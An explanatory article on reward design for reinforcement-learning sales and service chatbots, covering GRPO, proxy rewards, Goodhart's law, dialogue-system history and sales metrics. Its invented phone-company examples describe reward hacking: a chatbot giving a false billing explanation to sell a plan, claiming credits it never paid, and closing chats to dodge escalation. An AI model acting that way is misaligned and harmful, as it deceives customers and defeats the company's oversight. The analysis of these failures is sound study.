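# Reward design and proxy objectives in sales and customer-service chatbots

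## What a reward does in a sales or service chatbot

A company can write the rules for a sales or customer-service chatbot by hand, or it can train the chatbot by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the chatbot tries different ways of handling a conversation, receives a number called the reward for each attempt, and shifts towards whatever brought higher rewards. Reward design means deciding which facts about a conversation go into the reward and how much each of them counts.

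An invented phone company uses a chatbot to sell three monthly plans (small, medium and unlimited) and handle complaints about bills. The chatbot can look up an account, explain a charge, credit money back, offer a plan, transfer the customer to a human employee (an escalation), or close the conversation. The company wants customers to pay for plans that suit them and to have their billing problems resolved, but it can't tell from the log at the end of a chat whether either has happened. So it bases the reward on two events that its systems do record: 4 points for a conversation that ends in a purchase and 2 points for one that ends without escalation. All numbers about this company are invented.

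### One conversation as a learning problem

A customer writes that her bill is 18 euros higher than last month. The state is the information the chatbot uses to choose its next move (her message, her plan, her recent bills), and the move is an action. The policy is the chatbot's rule for choosing an action in each state. In a language model, the policy is the model itself, because its parameters determine the probability of each possible reply. After the customer answers, the state changes and the chatbot may receive a reward. In this company's scheme, the reward stays at zero until the conversation ends.

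Mathematicians call a problem of this form a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, actions and, for every state and action, the probabilities of the next state and the next reward. "Markov" means that the state must contain everything from the past that affects what happens next. If the chatbot promised a credit in its second message and the state leaves the promise out, this condition fails, because the customer's next message will depend on a promise that the policy cannot take into account.

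Training aims at the return, the sum of all the rewards still to come:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at turn $t$, and $\gamma$ is the discount rate, which ranges from 0, where only the next reward counts, to 1, where a reward counts the same whenever it comes. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 for the customer with the wrong bill. At the start of the conversation, a sale after the chatbot's second message is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 points, and the same sale after its sixth message is worth 0.9⁵ × 4, or about 2.4. Training on that return favours pitching the plan before looking into the bill. This preference for early sales comes from $\gamma$, not from any measure on the company's list. The sum also ends with the conversation, so if the customer cancels her new plan three weeks later, the return doesn't change unless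 the company waits for that news and adds a term for it.

Dialogue researchers used this framework long before language models. Frampton and Lemon (2009), in *Recent research advances in Reinforcement Learning in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, credit Levin and Pieraccini with first proposing to learn a dialogue strategy as an MDP in 1997. Two years later, a group at AT&T Labs applied the idea to recorded calls with TOOT, a telephone service for train times, and ELVIS, which read out email. In *Reinforcement Learning for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Singh, Kearns and colleagues based TOOT's reward on a survey and gave it only at the last turn, with +1 if the caller would use the system again, 0 for "maybe" and −1 for no. AT&T then tested learned choices on live callers with NJFun, a telephone guide to leisure in New Jersey. Most systems of that decade rewarded finished tasks and short dialogues, with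 weights that Frampton and Lemon call fairly ad hoc. For sales, Liu (2025), in *Optimizing Conversational Product Recommendation via Reinforcement Learning*, proposed purchases as a delayed reward but reported no experiment. By 2026, researchers were training language-model agents against simulated customers, as in *SEAD* (2026) and *MIMESIS* (2026). *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) reports a live trial of trained support agents with 19,118 customers.

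### How training compares conversations

All three of these 2026 projects use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems and that the Chinese company DeepSeek later applied on a large scale in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each question the model writes a group of answers, 64 in the earlier work and 16 in the later. A program or a second model scores every answer. The advantage of an answer is the amount by which its reward exceeds the group's average, usually divided by the group's standard deviation:

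$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

As *COPO* (2025) explains, training then makes answers above the group's average more likely and answers below it less likely. PPO, an older method, needs an additional model, typically about as large as the one in training, to estimate the expected reward; GRPO uses the group's average instead. To keep the changes small, training caps what a single update can gain by shifting an answer's probability and penalizes the model for moving away from a reference copy of itself. For a service chatbot, the group contains whole conversations instead of answers. *SEAD* uses the simplest version of the advantage, reward minus average, with no division.

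Suppose the phone company samples four conversations that start from the same complaint about 18 euros. Their average reward is 4 and the standard deviation is 2.

| What happens (invented) | Sale | No escalation | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot finds a billing error and credits 18 euros; the customer then takes a larger plan | 4 | 2 | 6 | +1 |
| The chatbot states, falsely, that the small plan caused the charge; the customer buys a larger plan and the error stays on the bill | 4 | 2 | 6 | +1 |
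| The chatbot finds the error and credits 18 euros; the customer buys nothing | 0 | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| The chatbot sends a link to a help page; the customer gives up | 0 | 2 | 2 | −1 |

Training strengthens the honest sale and the false one equally, and it weakens the honest repair as much as the useless link. It can reinforce a false explanation without any intention to deceive, as long as one sampled conversation happens to contain that explanation and scores higher than the others.

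The 2 points for avoiding escalation had no effect here because all four conversations earned them, and subtracting the group average cancelled them out. Only differences in reward within a group affect training. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out that when every sample in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards. If the chatbot sells a plan in one conversation out of fifty, about 72% of groups of sixteen will contain no sale, and in those groups the other terms of the reward alone determine what the chatbot learns.

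A session-level reward, which scores the whole conversation, also doesn't separate the replies that led to the score from the others. In its basic form, GRPO gives every word of a conversation the same advantage, so the greeting that opened the false sale becomes more likely along with the falsehood. *DeepSeekMath* describes an alternative that scores each step of an answer and credits a word only with the scores of the steps that end at or after it. The counterpart in a chatbot is a turn-level reward, which scores each reply separately.

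### Proxy measures and reward hacking

A purchase and a conversation without escalation are proxy measures, which stand in for the outcome the company wants. The false explanation about the small plan is reward hacking, which is behaviour that raises the reward but that the designer did not want. The simulated customer can also hack its reward. *SEAD* leaves its customer model untrained because training ruins the role-play. A trained customer model accepts or refuses regardless of what the agent does, which forces the agent's success rate to around 50%.

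*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives what it describes as the first formal definition of reward hacking. It compares a proxy reward with the true reward, which captures what the designer wants, and calls the proxy unhackable if an increase in the expected proxy return can never reduce the expected true return. Hardly any proxy meets this condition, because across all policies, including those that choose partly at random, two rewards that rank policies differently are unhackable only if one of them is constant. An expected return adds up how often the agent takes each action in each state, times the reward for doing so. When neither reward is constant and the two rank policies differently, some change in policy will raise one of these sums and lower the other.

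The theorem rules out a guarantee, but proxies need not mislead in practice, because training visits only a small part of the space of policies. With TOOT, Singh and colleagues repeated four of their analyses using a different reward, whether callers thought they had completed their task, and got basically the same results apart from a weaker link with call length. However, they used only 146 recorded dialogues, and agreement between measures in old records is weak evidence that they will still agree once a system is trained to improve one of them. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) focuses on this problem. A proxy can track the true reward under the starting policy, but optimisation can break the correlation and leave the true reward lower than before training. The paper proposes penalising departures from the starting policy, which gives a provable lower bound on the improvement in true reward.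 *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) instead trains against a set of proxies that all correlate well enough with the true reward.

Economists know this problem as Goodhart's law. It comes from *Problems of monetary management* (Goodhart, 1975), a paper on British monetary policy, which states that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it to control something. The popular version, from a 1997 paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, is more general and says that a measure stops working well once people aim at it. In a chatbot, the pressure comes from training, which may involve thousands of comparisons like the one above. Reward hacking also seems to become more likely as models grow more capable, according to findings cited in the survey *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning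 from Human Feedback* (2023).

### Where the fault lies

When a trained chatbot does something its company dislikes, the company needs to know which part of the reward to repair.

Sometimes a reward is based on accurate records of the wrong thing. In the trial in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, one variant earned reward for resembling the style of human operators, which seems reasonable because operators do solve problems. In live use, this variant reached an automation rate, or containment (the share of conversations that end without escalation), of 78.58%, against 84.41% for the final GRPO agent. Experts who reviewed 800 conversations per model found critical errors in 2.8% of the style variant's conversations and 0.9% of the final agent's, though the confidence intervals for the two rates only just touch. The style variant still far exceeded the 63.3% automation rate of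 the system then in production, so a company that compared it only with that system would have considered it a success.

A reward can also fail when each measure is sound but the terms are badly combined. Suppose the phone company adds 3 points for a bill that its accounts department confirms as correct. The honest repair without a sale now earns 5 points, but the false sale still earns 6. Raising the 3 to 5 reverses the order without changing what anybody measures. The same problem can arise outside weighted sums. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) combines final customer satisfaction, a score for each turn and a penalty for costly actions such as compensation into a single advantage. In such a scheme, too light a penalty would make credits the easiest way to please customers, and too heavy a penalty would teach the agent to withhold money that customers are owed. Rewards for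 single turns can also make an agent worse. *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (2026) found that naively designed ones cut performance by up to 14 percentage points on the airline tasks of Tau-Bench, a test of customer-service agents with simulated users. The cause was a mismatch between how well those rewards separated good attempts from bad ones and the direction in which the advantages pushed the policy. After the researchers recalibrated the rewards and changed the advantage formula, the score of the larger of their two models rose from 58.0% to 69.5%.

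The score itself can also be wrong. Suppose a model judge, a language model that scores replies, decides whether the chatbot solved each complaint. The company may be right to reward solved complaints and may have weighted them correctly, but if the judge passes any reply that sounds assured, training will produce assured replies whether or not they solve the complaint. DeepSeek kept learned scoring models out of the reasoning tasks in *DeepSeek-R1* because it had found that they were susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale training. It used them for general helpfulness, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, for the same reason. Better labels only partly solve the problem. According to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a scoring model can generalise badly even from correctly labelled examples.

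Reading the highest-scoring conversations usually shows which fault the reward has. If the chatbot was rewarded for resolving a complaint but the customer's bill is still wrong, changing the reward's weights will not fix the problem.

### Rewards, prompts and release decisions

The phone company could use its sales figure without training on it. It might write "Aim to sell a larger plan in one conversation out of ten" into the chatbot's prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. Or it might build several versions of the chatbot and release the one that sells most. People often say that the chatbot "optimises for" sales in all these cases, but each method shapes its behaviour differently.

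A reward in training changes the model's parameters. Whatever behaviour scored well in the samples becomes more likely, including tricks that nobody thought of, even if the model never receives a description of the reward. Deleting the reward afterwards does not change the chatbot's behaviour, which persists until someone retrains it. A target in the prompt leaves the parameters unchanged and relies on the model's tendency to follow instructions. Because this involves no search through scored attempts, the risk is instead that the model may interpret the target too literally or neglect the customer's question to pursue it. Deleting the target from the prompt removes the instruction from the next conversation onwards.

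People may also use a figure to choose which version of a chatbot to release. One choice among five candidates exerts far less pressure than thousands of training steps, but it can still go wrong. In offline tests for *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, the style-trained variant matched customers' intents better than a variant with a policy-based reward, though it also made more things up. A team that went by intent match alone would have favoured the style-trained variant, which came last among the trained agents on automation in the nine-day live trial. The pressure also accumulates with repeated choices. Suppose the phone company keeps customer ratings out of the reward as a check measure, a figure that it only watches, but then releases the version with the best ratings month after month. The ratings have then become a target, and they will slowly lose their value as a check.

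## Describing the conversation as a decision problem

Before the phone company decides what to reward, it has to define what the chatbot knows and can do at each turn, when a conversation ends, and how much a later reward counts compared with an earlier one. These choices determine which policies the chatbot can learn.

### The state

The state could be everything the system has logged so far. Singh and colleagues treat this as the true decision problem in their work on TOOT, the train-timetable service. Each state is the whole dialogue so far, and the next state is the same dialogue with one more turn added. The Markov condition holds because the state includes everything from the past. However, hardly any state occurs twice, so a method that judges an action by the results of earlier tries in the same state has almost no data. The researchers therefore reduced each dialogue to a few variables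 and hoped that dialogues with the same values would continue in much the same way.

A poor choice of state variables can make a system repeat the same action endlessly. One version of TOOT's state recorded whether the system had a departure city but not whether the caller had confirmed it. Asking the caller to confirm the city would leave the state unchanged, so a policy that asked once would keep asking forever. The learned policy happened to avoid this.

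*Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Litman and colleagues, 2000) applies the same approach to NJFun, the telephone guide to leisure in New Jersey. NJFun needs three facts from a caller: an activity, a place and a time of day. It uses 14 variables to run the call, but the learning method uses only seven. These record whether NJFun has greeted the caller, which fact it is working on, how confident the speech recogniser is (or whether the caller has confirmed or denied the value), whether it has a value, how often it has asked, which kind of grammar the recogniser used, and whether earlier facts caused trouble. They leave out the town's name because it doesn't affect whether NJFun should ask for confirmation.

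Only 62 combinations of these values can occur in a call. In 42 of them NJFun has a choice between two actions, such as an open or a more directed question, or confirming a value or moving on. That still leaves 2⁴², or about 4.4 trillion, possible policies. To choose among them, the researchers estimated the probability of each next state by counting. If NJFun took action $a$ in state $s$ 100 times and reached state $s'$ in 30 of them, then $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is 0.3. They then computed the value of every action from the values of the states it leads to:

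$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Here $R(s,a)$ is the average reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and the sum is the value of the best action in each possible next state, weighted by that state's probability. The best policy picks the action with the highest $Q$ in every state.

Language-model agents can use the full history because they generalize across similar conversations. They can apply what they learn from one complaint about an 18-euro charge to another that is worded differently. Shortening the history is still risky. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, Iregbulem and Yakhmi trained a smaller neural network on logs from the airline Aeroméxico's chatbot, using only the last two turns as the state. They found that the same two turns could occur in quite different situations. Adding the chatbot's previous action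 to the state raised the network's agreement with the existing system from 91.4% to 92.7% on test conversations.

### What NJFun's reward improved

To collect data, the researchers had 54 AT&T employees phone NJFun with set tasks, such as finding a winery near Lambertville that opens in the morning. NJFun picked at random wherever it had a choice, which produced 311 varied dialogues. The policy computed from them opens with "How may I help you?", asks narrower questions if it has to ask again, and mostly confirms a value when the recogniser's confidence is low. Another 21 employees then tried the learned policy in 124 dialogues.

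The researchers chose the strictest of several possible measures as the reward. NJFun received +1 if it searched its database for exactly the activity, place and time in the task, and −1 otherwise. The researchers could compute this reward from the logs only because they had set the tasks themselves. With ordinary callers, the logs would record what NJFun searched for but not what the caller wanted.

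| Measure (range) | Random choices | Learned policy | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact completion, the reward (−1 to 1) | 0.048 | 0.274 | 0.059 |
| Completion with partial credit (−1 to 3) | 1.72 | 2.18 | 0.029 |
| Correctly recognised facts (0 to 3) | 2.48 | 2.67 | 0.038 |
| Caller's verdict: good, so-so or bad (−1 to 1) | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| "Easy to find the place" (1 to 5) | 3.38 | 3.39 | 0.98 |
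| "Knew what I could say" (1 to 5) | 3.71 | 3.64 | 0.71 |
| "NJFun understood" (1 to 5) | 3.42 | 3.52 | 0.58 |
| "Would use it regularly" (1 to 5) | 2.87 | 2.72 | 0.55 |

Exact completion rose from 52% to 64% of dialogues, but the increase fell just short of the usual threshold for significance. The two other measures that improved are based on the same three facts, so their gains add little independent evidence. None of the callers' five ratings changed significantly, although fewer callers gave extreme answers in either direction. The test included only 21 people, so it could easily have missed a modest change in satisfaction. The result gives no reason to expect completed tasks to lead to satisfaction, but it doesn't show that NJFun's reward harmed satisfaction either.

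The average also combines a rise in task completion from 46% to 69% on each caller's third to sixth tasks with a fall from 66% to 55% on the first two, though the fall may be due to chance. Singh and colleagues suspect that the policy suits practised callers slightly better, because most of its training dialogues came from people who had already used NJFun at least twice. The state didn't include a caller's experience, so the policy couldn't treat beginners differently. This would matter for a company whose customers make contact once a year, since most of them would be beginners.

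The model's forecast was also inaccurate. It predicted an average reward of 0.534 for the learned policy, and the 12 training dialogues that happened to follow that policy averaged 0.67, but the average with live callers was 0.274. Part of the gap may be due to chance, and part probably comes from choosing the policy because it looked best on the same data used for the forecast.

### When the customer's aim is hidden

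A customer who asks why her bill is so high may want one charge removed, or she may want a cheaper plan. The full history doesn't settle which. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) describes this situation by separating the state from what the agent observes. It adds a set of possible observations and, for each state and action, the probability of each observation. The agent can then hold a belief, which assigns a probability to every possible state, and update it after each turn:

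$$b'(s') \propto \Omega(o \mid s', a)\sum_{s} T(s' \mid s,a)\,b(s)$$

Here $b$ is the old belief and $b'$ the new one, $T$ gives the probability of moving from one state to another, and $\Omega$ gives the probability of observing $o$ after action $a$ leads to state $s'$. The update gives more weight to states that make the customer's actual answer likely.

In an invented example, 70% of customers who ask this question want a charge removed and 30% want a cheaper plan. The chatbot earns 1 point for addressing the right request and nothing otherwise. If it goes straight to the charge, its expected score is 0.7 points. Suppose it first asks, "Is this about one charge, or about what you pay every month?", and the answer matches the customer's aim nine times in ten. If she answers "one charge", the probability that she wants it removed rises from 0.7 to 0.63/0.66, or about 0.95. If she gives the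 other answer, the probability that she wants a cheaper plan rises from 0.3 to about 0.79. By following the answer, the chatbot addresses the right request 90% of the time. Asking the question earns no points itself, but the information gained raises the expected score by 0.2 points.

Whether the chatbot should ask depends on the discount $\gamma$. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, asking is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which is still more than the 0.7 from guessing. With $\gamma$ at 0.7, asking is worth 0.63, and the best policy is to guess. Iregbulem and Yakhmi set $\gamma$ to 0 because they had no simulated customer with which to estimate later rewards. With $\gamma$ at 0, asking is worth nothing unless the designer rewards the question itself.

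Researchers disagree about what belongs in the hidden part of the state. *IntentRL* (2026), which trains agents to ask clarifying questions before a research task, assumes the user's intent stays fixed throughout the dialogue. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) lets it change from turn to turn, which seems closer to a complaint where a customer first wants a refund and then decides to leave. *U-Fold* (2026) divides the state into the database and the user. The agent learns about the database through tool results and about the user through her replies. A chatbot can be wrong about either, but it can look up only what is in the database.

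These agents don't usually calculate a belief with the formula. Singh and colleagues had already ruled that out for TOOT because they didn't know which features a belief would need. A language model works from the conversation history and learns, at best, to act as if it had inferred the aim. The POMDP still helps the designer list what the chatbot cannot see. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test built on simulated company records, the agent doesn't see the customer's private instruction, the raw records or the checks that decide whether it succeeded. In a real company, the chatbot may also be unable to see evidence that staff can.

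### The actions

A chatbot that picks from prepared replies has a small set of actions, and a person can read all of them before launch. Iregbulem and Yakhmi gave their model 98 replies, after merging some of the roughly 140 they found in the logs of Aeroméxico's chatbot. NJFun's designers used learning only for choices on which experts disagreed. They ruled out obvious mistakes, such as saying goodbye in the first turn, and made sure every random choice would sound sensible to a caller. However, a policy limited to prepared replies can never find one that nobody wrote, and it can also choose the wrong one. After reinforcement learning, the Aeroméxico model answered "Jajajaa", a laugh, by starting a flight search. Its two developers blindly rated 100 cases where its choice differed from the existing chatbot's, and they preferred the new choice in 34 and the old one in 30.

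Free text removes that limit. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10²⁰⁰ possible fifty-word replies, too many for anyone to review in advance. One of them is the false explanation that sold a larger plan in the phone company's training. For product recommendation, Liu allows the chatbot either to choose from a pool of prepared sentences or to use replies generated by a language model. The state includes a list of numbers, computed by a language model, that represents the conversation so far. It also includes the number of turns left, so that the policy can learn to make its important moves before the customer loses interest. A compliance filter blocks forbidden replies before the customer sees them, so it restricts the available actions and is not part of the reward.

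To protect privacy, Liu's training environment may return the most common customer reply and the average conversion rate from past sessions instead of an individual's reply and purchase. This would make the data less noisy but also remove unusual customers. For example, if most people who hear an offer ask about its price, training may never expose the policy to a customer who says her last bill was wrong.

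The designer must also decide how much text makes up one action. *Agent Lightning* (2025) counts everything that a model writes in a single call as one action. Other systems treat each token, a word or piece of a word, as an action. This choice changes how much the discount factor $\gamma$ reduces later rewards. If $\gamma$ is 0.99 and applies to every token, a reward that comes after a 200-token reply keeps only about 13% of its value, and training will favour short replies even if the designer did not intend this. If $\gamma$ applies to whole replies, the same reward keeps 99% of its value.

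Many customer-service actions, such as paying a refund, transferring the customer or ending the call, do more than send text. If the message and the payment are separate actions, the chatbot can write that it has credited 18 euros without crediting anything. The designer can combine them into one action, so that the message appears only when the payment goes through.

*CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this in a test of 120 tasks from banking, telecommunications and four other regulated fields. The agent drafts the business action, the simulated customer confirms its details, and only then does the surrounding software submit it. The paper compares this arrangement with one in which the agent submits the action itself, using 120 recorded runs of GPT-5.4. The share of runs with both a correct result and a correct procedure was 20.83% when the software submitted the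 action and 0.83% when the agent did. Most of that drop came from checks aimed at direct submission. Without those checks, the share for direct submission was 18.33%, a difference from 20.83% that chance could easily explain. Having the software submit the action prevents submission without confirmation, but on this evidence it doesn't make the agent handle the rest of the conversation better.

### When the episode ends

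An episode is the series of events over which training adds up rewards. Most designers end it when the chat closes, because the log is then complete and training can proceed. A reward computed at that moment misses later returns of the phone, repeat contacts and cancellations. If the customer with the wrong bill comes back a week later, her second chat starts a new episode with its own 2 points for avoiding escalation. Training doesn't encourage the chatbot to bring her back, but it doesn't lower the first chat's reward when she returns either.

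If the chatbot can close the chat, its policy also controls when the episode ends and points stop accruing. Suppose the phone company's customer is annoyed and has a 60% chance of asking for a human in her next message. Answering her earns the chatbot an expected 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 points for avoiding escalation, while thanking her and closing the chat earns the full 2. The company can prevent this by letting only the customer close the chat, or by counting a request for a human in the next few days as part of the same episode.

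A reward given only at the end of a conversation can still depend on earlier events if the state records them. In CXBench, the state contains the business records, the customer's private facts, the drafts and the full interaction history. After each run, one check examines the final records and another examines the conversation, for example to see whether a bank's agent told a customer that she had to confirm her dispute in writing. Across seven models and 840 runs, 69.29% ended with the right records but only 13.81% passed both checks. A reward based only on the final records would also have gone to runs that got the records right but skipped a required step.

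A model judge does part of the second check, so the size of the gap depends on its verdicts. On 120 conversations that an expert also reviewed, 95.4% of the judge's failing verdicts were correct, compared with 69.7% of its passing ones, which suggests the judge was not too harsh. However, the researchers had used the same conversations to refine the judge, and the customers were simulated.

Ending later also has drawbacks. If the phone company waits 30 days, it will know whether the customer kept the plan, but it can't learn anything from the conversation until then. Some customers will cancel for reasons unrelated to the chatbot's replies, such as moving abroad, which adds noise to the reward. Training with simulated customers makes the problem harder, because someone has to build a model of when real customers cancel and come back.

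The discount factor $\gamma$ has to suit where the episode ends. Singh and colleagues found that reasonable values of $\gamma$ made no difference to NJFun's policy and set it to 1. Calls to NJFun lasted at most a dozen or so turns. Yu and colleagues also use 1, since all of their reward arrives at the end. But even a mild discount adds up over a month of daily steps. With $\gamma = 0.9$ per day, an event on day 30 keeps about 4% of its weight.

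### Quitting a sales call as a stopping problem

Manzoor, Ascarza and Netzer (2025), in *Learning When to Quit in Sales Conversations*, study a decision problem with only two actions. Their agent listens silently while a salesperson talks to a prospect, and at set times it chooses to wait or to quit. The state is the transcript so far. Mathematicians call this an optimal stopping problem. If $\tau$ is the moment of quitting, the agent should maximise

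$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\tau-1} w_t + q_\tau\right]$$

where $w_t$ is the reward for waiting through period $t$ and $q_\tau$ is the reward at the end. A sale earns 1, but only if the agent never quits. Waiting has a negative reward, equal to the sales that the salesperson could have expected from spending the same time on other calls.

The data are 11,627 calls from one month at a large European telecommunications firm, in which 79 salespeople offered mobile customers an electricity contract. Only 5.5% of the calls ended in a sale. Successful calls lasted 630 seconds on average and failed ones 169, but failures were so common that they took up 82% of the time. The average call lasted 195 seconds, so 30 seconds spent on other calls would produce about 0.0085 sales. These averages give a rough threshold for quitting. If the agent's only chance to quit comes after 60 seconds, the time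 left in the call would produce about 0.16 sales elsewhere if the call is going to succeed and 0.03 if it is going to fail. The agent should therefore quit when the chance of a sale is below about 3.5%.

The agent could learn from old recordings because it listens silently and doesn't affect the conversation. If it waits, the call continues as it did in the recording, and if it quits, the episode ends. The recording therefore shows what reward each action would have earned. But a chatbot's log doesn't show how the customer would have responded to a different reply.

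For each training call, Manzoor and colleagues worked out the best moment to quit in hindsight, then trained GPT-4.1 to output "wait" or "quit" accordingly. With their figures, the cost of waiting reaches the value of a sale only after about 3,545 seconds. The longest successful call lasted 3,094 seconds, so the best choice in hindsight was to stay in every call that ended in a sale and quit every other call at the first opportunity. The cost of time matters more in the next step, where the researchers tuned the confidence threshold for quitting on a separate set of calls, working backwards from the last decision point.

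They tested the agent by replaying 2,438 further calls, which contained 132 sales and 128 hours of talk. When it could quit after 60 or 90 seconds, it saved 46 hours and kept 128 of the sales (the paper's introduction gives 130). If salespeople spent those hours on new calls with the usual success rate, they could expect 47 more sales, a net gain of 33%. A version that could also quit after 30 seconds saved 69 hours, or 54% of the time, and raised the expected gain to 37%. The abstract gives this 54% alongside "preserving nearly all sales", but the paper's separate results for stronger and weaker salespeople add up to only 110 of the 132 sales kept. The expected gain also depends on having enough equally good leads to call, and a firm that had already called everybody on its list would save time but lose a sixth of its sales.

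Other policies did worse than the stopping agent. Models that used GPT-4.1 only to predict whether a call would end in a sale, with cut-offs that ignored the cost of time, still beat the salespeople. The best reinforcement-learning method achieved a 4% gain, but it used a much smaller network, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the learning method. When deciding whether to end a call, the salespeople relied heavily on hearing "no me interesa" ("I'm not interested"), which occurs in the first minute of only 7.4% of failed calls.

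Six months later the firm ran a similar campaign for customers of a cheaper brand. Without retraining, the faster version kept 275 of 405 sales, and the expected gain fell to 16%. All these figures come from replayed recordings at one firm, for one product and in one language. Nobody has yet shown how salespeople would react to being told to hang up. The agent also cannot advise them to continue a call they want to end. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4.1, supported the study financially.

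The reward also counts a sale once the customer confirms the contract, even if they cancel later, and it ignores how an abandoned call affects the person on the other end. That may be tolerable in cold calling, where many people would be glad of a shorter call. But if the phone company used the same reward for complaints, it would favor hanging up on a customer with a wrong bill and a 2% chance of buying something.

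### The phone company's decision problem

The phone company can now write down its own version, again with invented details.

| Choice | The company's version |
|---|---|
| State | All messages so far, results of account lookups, credits promised and offers made |
| Actions | A written reply, alone or joined to one step: look up the account, credit up to 25 euros, offer a plan, transfer the customer, close the chat |
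| Ending | The chatbot closes the chat or transfers the customer, or she stays silent for a day |
| Discount | 1 |

The reward is 4 points if a newly bought plan is in force when the episode ends, and 2 points if the customer has not reached a human employee by then. One policy for complaints about a high bill offers a larger plan immediately, while another checks the bill, corrects any error and only then mentions a plan. The company tries each policy with episodes that end when the chat closes and with episodes that end 30 days later. In the longer episodes, any further contact about the same bill is part of the same episode.

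| Policy and ending | Plan in force | No human contact | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer first, ends with the chat | 30% | 90% | 3.00 |
| Repair first, ends with the chat | 20% | 95% | 2.70 |
| Offer first, ends after 30 days | 15% | 50% | 1.60 |
| Repair first, ends after 30 days | 18% | 90% | 2.52 |

With the same points for each event, the best policy is to sell first if the episode ends with the chat, but to repair the bill if it ends 30 days later. Half of the quick sales don't last the month, and many of those customers later talk to an employee about the billing error that the chatbot ignored.

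Discounting can reverse this result again if the company awards the points when the chat closes and, on day 30, subtracts the points for whatever didn't last. Without discounting, the totals are the same as before. With a discount factor of 0.9 a day, the later deductions almost vanish, and offering first scores 2.94 points against 2.69 for repairing first. With these numbers, repairing first remains the better policy only if the daily discount factor is above about 0.95.

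## Measuring success in sales: conversion, revenue and added sales

The phone company's reward gives 4 points for any plan that is active when the episode ends. The score is the same whether the plan is small or unlimited, and whether the customer had already made up her mind or needed advice. Other sales measures capture these differences, but they tend to be available only later or to need data that a single conversation doesn't contain.

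### What each measure counts

| Measure | What it counts | What it misses | When the company knows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion rate | Share of conversations or visitors that end in a purchase | Prices, costs and returns | When the chat or visit ends |
| Revenue per visitor | Money taken, divided by all visitors | The seller's costs | At payment, or after refunds |
| Profit, or seller's surplus | Price minus the seller's cost | Whether the customer gains | At payment, if costs are known |
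| Kept purchases | Purchases that customers don't return or cancel in a set period | Unhappy customers who do neither | After the return period |
| Added sales | Purchases that would not have happened without the chatbot | Which individual sales these were | After an experiment with many customers |

A conversion rate depends on what the company divides purchases by. If it divides by conversations, the chatbot can raise the rate by starting chats only with people who are about to buy. Dividing by all visitors prevents this, because the chatbot doesn't control who visits.

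Revenue per shopper equals the conversion rate times the average spending per buyer, and the two can move in opposite directions. Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, studied 44,614 shoppers who asked a question before buying on a large cross-border shopping platform. Two-thirds of them, chosen at random, got answers from a chatbot built on a language model. The rest got an automatic notice that no service was available. The chatbot raised the conversion rate by 21.7% but revenue per shopper by only 16.3%, because each buyer spent 4.5% less on average (1.217 × 0.955 is about 1.16). The drop in spending may be due to chance, but a manager who looked only at conversion would have overstated the revenue gain by a third.

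Revenue also leaves out the seller's costs. Suppose the phone company spends 12 euros a month to provide a plan that it sells for 20, and 10% of customers take it. If the chatbot takes 5 euros off the price, 14% take it. The conversion rate rises by 40% and monthly revenue per customer rises from 2.00 to 2.10 euros, but profit falls from 0.80 to 0.42. A chatbot that can offer discounts and is rewarded for conversion or revenue will learn to offer them even when they reduce profit.

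The seller's surplus is the price minus the seller's cost, and the buyer's surplus is what the product is worth to the buyer minus the price. A reward based on profit counts only the seller's surplus, so it rises when a customer overpays. Returns and cancellations reflect the customer's own judgement, but only after a delay. Fang and colleagues followed returns for a year and found no detectable change among the chatbot's customers. The share of good ratings rose by 4.5%, though the evidence is weak. They warn that returns can understate dissatisfaction where sending a product back is expensive. The platform withheld the chat transcripts, so nobody outside it can check whether the chatbot described the products truthfully. Two of the researchers were consultants to the platform at the time, and a third was an employee.

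### Sales that would have happened anyway

Suppose 1,000 of the phone company's customers chat with the chatbot and 80 of them buy a plan. The sales report credits the chatbot with 80 sales. If 70 of those customers would have bought anyway, the chatbot caused only 10. (These numbers are invented.) No log can identify the 10, because each customer either had the chat or didn't. The company can only estimate an average:

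$$\text{added sales per customer} = P(\text{buys} \mid \text{chatbot}) - P(\text{buys} \mid \text{no chatbot})$$

Comparing people who chatted with people who didn't overstates the chatbot's effect on sales, since people who ask about a plan are already more interested. To measure added sales, the company has to hide the chatbot from a random group of visitors and compare sales for everyone in both groups, including those who never open the chat. Statisticians call this an intention-to-treat comparison.

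This comparison needs a lot of visitors. If 8% of visitors chat, the 1,000 conversations come from 12,500 visits. Suppose 275 of those visitors would buy without a chatbot and 285 would buy with one. Chance alone typically changes a count of that size by about 17, so the company couldn't reliably distinguish the 10 added sales from random variation. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase at this rate, it would need roughly 530,000 visitors in each group. The company can therefore use added sales to decide whether to keep the chatbot, but not as the reward for a single conversation.

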